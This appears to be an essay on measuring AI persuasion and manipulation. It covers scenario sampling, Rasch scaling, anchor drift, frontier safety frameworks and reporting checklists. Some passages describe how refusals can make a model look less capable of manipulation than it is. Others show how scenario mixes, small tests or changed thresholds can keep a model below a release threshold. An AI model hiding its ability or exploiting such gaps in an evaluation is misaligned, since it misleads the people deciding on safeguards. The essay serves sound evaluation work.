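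The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health shows how to check an existing result. Ho and colleagues' model included a fixed effect for each of the ten emails and a random effect for each employee, but the terms they list don't allow training to work better on some emails than on others. Their confidence interval for the benefit of training therefore applies only to those ten emails. In their published rates, the gap between the control group and the average of the four trained groups ranged from −0.3 percentage points on the password email to 3.0 on the evacuation email. Treating these ten gaps as a sample gives an average benefit of 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.6, so training would probably have a small benefit on other emails from the same library too.

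### Why more people can't replace more scenarios

The click rates for those ten emails have a standard deviation of about 9.9 percentage points. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models, testing each on a single theme drawn at random from a large collection that varies this much. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 9.9, or about 14 points, from the choice of themes alone. Adding recipients would not reduce this error.

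A crossed design removes most of this error, because both models get the easy themes and both get the hard ones. What remains is the interaction:

smallest possible standard error = √2 × interaction standard deviation / √(number of scenarios)

With an interaction standard deviation of 5 points, this floor is 3.5 points with 4 scenarios and 1.4 points with 25. Without crossing, reaching 1.4 points would take about 100 scenarios for each model.

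The table gives the standard error of the difference between two models, in percentage points, again for models that succeed about 30% of the time. It adds the chance error from a limited number of conversations.

| Conversations per model | 4 scenarios | 25 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

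Four hundred conversations spread over 25 scenarios are as informative as an unlimited number spread over 4. In practice, the 25 scenarios are better, because 4 scenarios provide very little data to estimate the interaction, so the confidence interval has to be wider. Even with unlimited conversations, the 95% interval would be about ±11 points with 4 scenarios and ±3 points with 25.

The number of people matters once there are enough scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, an evaluator needs a standard error of about 1.8 points, which here takes 25 scenarios and nearly 4,000 conversations per model.

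Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same limit in terms of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Adding participants can't always give a study enough power, though they note that many researchers assume it will. In one of their examples, the effect is half a standard deviation, each condition has its own stimuli, and the stimuli account for 30% of the variation. Their formula implies that power can't exceed about 20% with 8 stimuli in total, or about 70% with 32, however many people take part. If people and stimuli vary about equally, their rule of thumb is to enlarge whichever sample is smaller. Adding 10 stimuli to an experiment with 10 stimuli and 300 people helps far more than adding 10 people.

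They also show that giving each participant different stimuli is more efficient than showing everyone the same few. For a persuasion test with a fixed budget, this means spreading the conversations over as many good scenarios as possible, while still testing every model on all of them. The work of writing and piloting scenarios limits how many can be used.

The interaction of 5 points is an assumption, and the real figure probably depends on the kind of test. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, the gap between two political issues was 6.1 to 7.3 points for all four chatbots, so there was no sign of an interaction. In the test on eating less meat, fifteen models ranked quite differently against an easy simulated person than against a hard one, which hints at a large interaction. An evaluator can estimate the interaction roughly from a pilot with several models, then use the formula above to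 choose the number of scenarios.

#### When more scenarios stop helping

Extra scenarios can't make up for a lack of variety elsewhere in the test. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents. An agent's score depends on both its underlying model and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Within single benchmarks, rankings of whole agents were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but rankings of the underlying models were less so (0.15 to 0.84). Most of these benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and some models worked better with one scaffold than another. With the same scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

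In an automated persuasion test, the simulated target is in much the same position as the scaffold. Adapting Hardy and colleagues' formula, the best reliability that any number of scenarios can achieve is:

maximum reliability = V / (V + W / number of simulated targets)

Some models do better against particular simulated targets. If the variance this causes is half the variance in skill between models, a test with one simulated target can't have a reliability above 0.67. Three targets would raise the limit to 0.86. An evaluator who has already written 50 scenarios would therefore probably gain more from adding two more simulated targets than from writing another 50 scenarios.

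### Putting models and scenarios on one scale

If the regression's person and interaction terms are left out, what remains is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is the simplest form of item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard exam questions are and how able the students are at the same time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

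A model whose skill equals the scenario's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its skill is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Only the difference between skill and difficulty matters, so adding 10 to every skill and every difficulty would not change these probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the average difficulty of a fixed group of scenarios is a convenient choice.

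Researchers already apply such methods to AI on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, although no model had taken all of them. The researchers extended the formula above with a slope for each benchmark, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Models that had taken several benchmarks linked those benchmarks together, and the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer.

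Their method could place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if the old one scored near zero on every current benchmark. But they suspect that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. When nearly every score is close to zero, we can tell that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Persuasion scenarios in which almost nobody gives in have the same problem.

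Thousands of students may take an exam, but a persuasion test may include only ten models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Repeating a scenario with more people gives a very precise estimate of how hard it is for those ten models, but it may be easier or harder for an eleventh. With so few models, it is also better to leave out the slopes, which take more data to estimate than the difficulties do.

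It would be much cheaper to have a language model rate the scenarios' difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested this approach on questions from a large reading and writing test. The best result, from GPT-4.1, was a weighted kappa of 0.578 between the model's ratings and the measured difficulty. All the models struggled to recognise hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. The researchers suggest that more capable models rate most questions as easy because they can answer them easily. Persuasion scenarios aren't exam questions, but a highly persuasive model could well misjudge them in the same way. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses a safer method, estimating each task's difficulty from the results of many language models that attempted it.

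### Linking studies with anchor scenarios

Evaluators repeat an anchor scenario unchanged in several studies so that they can put the results on one scale. For example, a 2025 study might test model A and a 2026 study might test model B. Both would use the same anchors, all similar in difficulty, and the 2026 study would add harder scenarios.

| | Anchors | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2025) | 40% | Not tested |
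| Model B (2026) | 60% | 20% |

B has 2.25 times A's odds of success on the anchors, so comparing A's 40% there with B's 20% on the new scenarios would make B look weaker than it is. The table also shows that the new scenarios are harder, since B's odds fall from 1.5 on the anchors to 0.25, a sixth as high. If difficulty affects both models equally, A's odds would also fall to a sixth, from 0.67 to 0.11, and A would succeed about 10% of the time on the new scenarios.

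This works only if the people, the baseline and the rule for success also stay the same. The number of anchors matters too, because the comparison between A and B now depends only on the anchors. With four anchors and an interaction of 5 points, the standard error of that comparison can't fall below 3.5 points.

Evaluators can also link two sets of scenarios by running the same model on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes both options in terms of exams, where the anchors can be questions that appear in several versions of a test or people who take several versions. The researchers used models that had answered every part of a large benchmark to put the parts on a common scale. Running a pilot's reference model on new scenarios creates the same kind of link, even if the old scenarios have leaked into training data. Using both kinds of link is safer, because if they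 give different results, something has changed that the evaluator doesn't know about.

Anchors also need to cover the range of skill that the evaluator expects. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of reference models to calibrate a reusable set of anchors with the Rasch model. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, too few anchors are near its level to place it accurately, so the method generates new items near that level and adds them to the existing scale.

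A follow-up study should include anchors to link its results to earlier ones, and new scenarios to check that the earlier results didn't depend on the old scenarios. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original, in case the first result came from peculiarities of the original set.

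### How anchors drift

An anchor can become harder even if its wording stays the same, because people may hear about a type of fraud, get used to chatbots or grow tired of a political argument. Nobody seems to have measured this drift in persuasion tests yet, but an evaluator can look for it by running a frozen reference model, one whose version and settings never change, on the anchors in every study.

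These are invented results for a reference model:

| Anchor | Success rate in 2025 | Success rate in 2027 | Odds in 2027 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 40% | 12% | 0.20 |

The reference model's odds of success on the first three anchors fell by about a third. The model hasn't changed, so people have probably become harder to persuade, or the second study recruited warier people. Either way, the evaluator can adjust for the change by comparing new models with the reference model's latest results. Suppose a new model succeeds 40% of the time on anchor 2 in 2027. The reference model also succeeded 40% of the time in 2025 but now succeeds only 31% of the time, so the new model's odds are about 1.5 times as high. Comparing the new model with the 2025 result would have hidden this improvement.

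The fourth anchor became much harder than the others, perhaps because a similar case was in the news. It should no longer serve as an anchor, but it can stay in the test as a new scenario with a new difficulty. This check needs enough people. With 50 per anchor in each study, chance could explain much of the difference between anchor 4 and the rest, but with 400 it could not.

Exam designers have formal tests for finding questions that are unusually hard for one group, given how that group does overall. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used two of these tests to check that its anchors behaved similarly across languages. An evaluator could compare years instead of languages. One of the tests compares only respondents with similar total scores, and it gave no result for about 32% of item-language combinations, mostly because too few cases were comparable. With only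 a handful of models, a simple table like the one above is more practical.

If people have learned to recognise the style of 2025 chatbots, a frozen reference will lose more of its persuasive effect than a newer model would. The adjustment will then overstate how much harder the anchors have become and make the new model look more skilled than it is. A second reference with a different style, or a fixed text written by a person, would help detect this. If all the references become less persuasive at the same rate, the public has probably become warier in general.

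### When a single score fails

The Rasch model assumes that a scenario that is harder than another for one AI model is harder for all of them. If the models have different strengths, a single score can be badly misleading, as in this invented example with equal numbers of attempts:

| | Charity appeals | Financial advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| Model D | 25% | 40% | 32.5% |

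A Rasch analysis would give both models the same skill. It would predict that each succeeds 37.5% of the time with charity appeals and 27.5% with financial advice, and all four predictions would be wrong by 12.5 percentage points. Someone worried about investment fraud needs to know that D is the more dangerous model, and no single score can show this. The evaluator should report a separate score for each kind of scenario.

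Prediction errors show where a single scale is inadequate. Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. But Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran automated tests of persuasion and found only weak agreement between them, which is a reason to expect that one scale won't cover everything from political argument to scams.

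Small departures don't justify giving up the single score. If one model is 5 points better than another on average and the interaction standard deviation is also 5 points, the better model will be ahead in about three out of four scenarios. Its average is still a useful summary, though a poor guide to any particular scenario. A profile would be more informative if the better model were ahead in little more than half the scenarios, or if the scenarios where it did worse were mostly of one kind.

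Evaluators should decide on the kinds of scenario before they see the results, because with enough ways of dividing up 25 scenarios, some division will make any two models look different. Profiles are also less precise than an overall comparison. If the 25 scenarios fall into five kinds with five scenarios each, and the interaction within each kind is still 5 points, the smallest possible standard error for a comparison rises from 1.4 points overall to 3.2 points per kind. For the same effort, evaluators would do better to use two or three kinds that matter for the decision, with at least ten scenarios in each, than many kinds with a few scenarios each.

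## Reporting persuasion results used in safety decisions

A persuasion score can influence whether a developer releases a model and which safeguards it adds. The people making these decisions often did not run the test, so they depend on what the evaluator reports.

### Who relies on the results

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and the European Commission says it helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of the most advanced models. One of the four risks it names is harmful manipulation. The definition covers distorting what people believe or do by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", particularly over several turns of conversation and when people can't tell it is happening.

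Developers who sign the Code agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must use tiers for the four risks the Code names, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test. They must also explain how they ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other versions of the model.

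That list covers much of what readers need, but it omits how difficult the scenarios were, and readers can learn little about that from five samples. If a tenth of the scenarios are very easy, five random samples will include none of them 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive details.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", but it defines "additional" as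 compared with a world without generative AI. The relevant baseline is therefore what a manipulator could do with human persuaders and ordinary text, so comparing a model only with last year's model isn't enough.

If Google DeepMind judges that a model has reached none of the company's levels, it treats the risk as acceptable for release. If the model has reached the manipulation level, the company must make a documented case that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it. A test that underestimates the model's ability to manipulate people could therefore lead the company to release the model without making that case.

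The company also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. This is reasonable if the scenarios were too easy. But the company should publish the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the threshold only because the model crossed it.

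In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the dangers that the company tracks before release. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, without specifying which criteria they failed, and that many of these risks require solutions at the level of society. It now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse to address them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

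In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements. The document reintroduces manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but it estimates probability and severity only for the other three and gives no tiers for manipulation. It is a public summary, so OpenAI's full framework may contain the tiers that the EU Code requires.

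OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch things that a test would miss, such as hundreds of accounts spreading the same message. But it is better at showing who tried to manipulate people than whether they succeeded. It also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so decisions about releasing those models have to rest on tests done in advance.

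### What published results disclose

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says the company's study of more than 10,000 people is part of the basis for how it tests its models. The table compares that study with two sets of automated results, one from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, published two months before OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and the other from Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison of nine tests.

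| | Google DeepMind's study | GPT-4.5 system card | Nine-test comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Public policy, finance and health | Con-artist and codeword games | Nine published tests |
| Clue to their difficulty | Control group's results | Other models' results | Other models' results |
| Targets | Online panels in the UK, the US and India | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini, plus a Claude model as a check |
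| Main baseline | Cards that favour one side | Other models | Other models |
| Willingness | Counts of manipulative techniques, in policy only | No refusals by GPT-4.5 in the codeword game | Scores with refusals counted as zero and with them excluded |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | About ±3 points for GPT-4.5's donation rate, from 1,000 conversations | 95% confidence intervals |
| Other models on the same material | No, only Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes, fifteen models from 2023 to 2026 |

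(The ±3 points is a calculation from the published donation rate and number of conversations.)

Google DeepMind's study is the only one of the three with human targets, but it tested a single model, so it can't show whether the risk is growing. The automated results allow comparisons between models but don't show how people would react. None of the three estimates each scenario's difficulty separately, so readers have to infer it from how well the control group or the other models did.

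A company's announcement of a result can also mislead. King describes the study's methods as a toolkit for measuring AI manipulation "in the real world", but according to a note in the same announcement, the study took place in a controlled lab setting and doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. A reader who remembers only King's description may apply the results too widely.

### A low score from a model that refused

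In the nine-test comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Its developer, Anthropic, could truthfully report that the model ranked near the bottom of fifteen for manipulation.

A reader could conclude that the released model, given these instructions, rarely manipulated the simulated target. The model refused nearly all of the codeword and con-artist games and declined to support the wrong answer in 84% of its 1,320 False Claim paragraphs.

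The reader couldn't conclude that the model is bad at manipulation. The refused games don't show how often it would win if it played. In False Claim it argued as instructed in only about 210 paragraphs, and it may have chosen the easier ones. The same model was one of the top two on four of the five tests of open persuasion, which is some reason to think it could manipulate well if it tried.

The result also doesn't show what would happen with human targets. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are becoming more manipulative either, because the comparison included no earlier Claude model. Refusals should matter less in tests under the Code, which requires developers to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also requires enough staff time to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

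The distinction between ability and willingness also matters for the Code's rule that a developer can skip independent outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If a persuasion benchmark counts refusals as failures, a model that is more persuasive but refuses more often could meet this condition. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. This should rule out such a model, but only if the developer has measured ability and willingness separately.

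### How the mix of scenarios can decide the result

Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards to any model that succeeds in at least 50% of persuasion attempts. The same invented model could land on either side of this threshold, depending on the mix of scenarios:

| Difficulty | Model's success rate | Share in mix A | Share in mix B | Share in mix C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
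| Medium | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall score** | | **49%** | **55%** | **31%** |

Replacing a tenth of the scenarios, all hard, with easy ones moves the model from just below the threshold to well above it. With mix C, even a much stronger model that succeeds in 80% of easy, 55% of medium and 20% of hard scenarios would score only 42.5%. Evaluators can cause such shifts without cheating. Adding harder scenarios as models improve is good practice, but it lowers every model's score and makes the threshold harder to reach unless the threshold is lowered too.

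Refusals can have the same effect. If the evaluator adds scenarios that the model always refuses, and these make up a fifth of the expanded test, a score of 55% falls to 44%.

A developer can avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each band of difficulty, or by using the same mix of difficulties for every model. It can also define the threshold relative to a reference model's results on the same scenarios. If the reference model succeeds 50%, 22% and 4.5% of the time on the easy, medium and hard scenarios, the new model's odds of success are 2.3 to 2.4 times the reference model's in every band.

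The evaluator has to calculate these odds ratios within each difficulty band. If they were calculated from the overall scores, they would range from 1.9 to 2.1 depending on the mix of scenarios, so the choice of mix could still determine whether a model crosses a threshold of 2. A relative threshold also doesn't show how many people a model would persuade, so the developer should publish the success rates as well.

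An average over contexts can also stay below the threshold even when the result in one context is well above it. A model that succeeds 65% of the time in finance and 40% in both health and politics averages 48%. King notes that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Google DeepMind's critical level also refers to specific high-stakes contexts, so each context should have its own threshold. With several thresholds, a model is more likely to cross one by chance, but the worst consequence is usually an unnecessary retest.

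The developer also has to decide in advance how to handle uncertainty. If a model counts as over the 50% threshold only when its whole 95% confidence interval is above 50%, the model has to score about 55% in a test with 400 conversations and 64% in a test with 50. The developer could then avoid crossing the threshold by running a smaller test. It is safer to treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval is below it, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger test.

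OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under the Code, developers have to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, for example about whether the test brought out everything the model can do.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The full task brief and the rule for success | Other researchers can't repeat the test without them. |
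| The difficulty of the scenarios, with results for each band | Readers can recalculate the score for a different mix. |
| Who the targets were, how and when they were recruited, or which model played them with what instructions | The same persuader can do much better against other targets. |
| Successes and attempts in every group, including the baseline | Readers can work out percentage points or odds ratios themselves. |
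| Open and indirect refusals, with scores that include and exclude them | A low score may reflect unwillingness. |
| The model version, its safeguards, instructions and reasoning setting | Each of these can change how often a model tries to persuade. |
| A confidence interval that allows for the choice of scenarios | An interval based only on the number of conversations is too narrow for claims about other scenarios. |
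| An earlier model's results from the same weeks and scenarios | A change in the public or in the test could otherwise look like a change in AI. |
| General capability scores for the same models | They show how much the persuasion test adds to standard benchmarks. |
| The threshold, when the developer set it, and any later change | Readers can check that the developer didn't choose it after seeing the result. |
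| What the evaluator withheld, and who has checked it | Readers can judge how much they are taking on trust. |

The items on refusals and general capability follow recommendations by Dementaviciute and colleagues. They also advise using several tasks that match the risk in question, more than one judge or simulated target, and a check against human judgements where possible. They suggest that regulators ask which tasks the evaluator used, what the model had to do and how refusals affected the score.

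An evaluator with little space should start with a table of each model's successes, attempts and refusals in each difficulty band. Readers can use it to calculate several of the other items and to see whether two models faced different mixes of difficulty.

### Publishing or withholding the scenarios

Other researchers can repeat and compare tests much more easily if the scenarios are public. Dementaviciute and colleagues considered only tests with public code, because otherwise they couldn't have checked a rebuilt version against the original. Google DeepMind has released everything needed to repeat its study with human participants, so another laboratory could provide the comparison the study lacks by running a different model on the same material.

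Publishing the scenarios also has drawbacks, because a developer may train its next model on them, even by accident, and a fraudster may learn from them.

The risk of misuse depends on what the evaluator publishes. A fraudster learns nothing new from an instruction to play a con artist and ask for money, but would find the messages that worked, or a list of cover stories ranked by success rate, more useful. This conflicts with the checklist, because readers need the difficulty estimates to interpret a score, and those estimates also show which lures work best. For fraud and phishing, the evaluator can publish the number of scenarios and the results for each band of difficulty without revealing which scenario belongs to which band.

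Keeping some scenarios secret helps reveal whether a model was trained on the test. To help prevent such training, the evaluator can add a canary string to the scenarios, a unique piece of text that lets developers find them in their training data and remove them. This only helps if developers search for the string, and it fails for copies of the scenarios that leave the string out. The Code mentions canary strings as one way to prevent training on test data.

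An outside evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every scenario, including those kept off the internet. Developers who sign the Code therefore agree not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without express permission. Outsiders can't easily verify that developers comply, so an evaluator should still replace some of the secret scenarios regularly.

Someone other than the developer also needs to confirm that withheld scenarios are as difficult as the report claims. Under the Code, developers can help show that a test is reproducible by giving the AI Office secure access to the data, the code and a description of the methods. An independent laboratory could do the same check, or hold the scenarios itself and run new models on them on request.

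The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret scenarios. This is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one word would change the code. When the evaluator retires and releases the scenarios, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they are the ones used in the original test. Retiring a few at a time leaves enough secret anchor scenarios to link the next study to the previous one.

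For political or consumer topics that are harmless to publish, the evaluator should release most of the scenarios and keep a smaller matched set secret. For fraud, it makes more sense to publish the method, the results by band and the hash, and to give the scenarios and transcripts only to a regulator or an independent laboratory.
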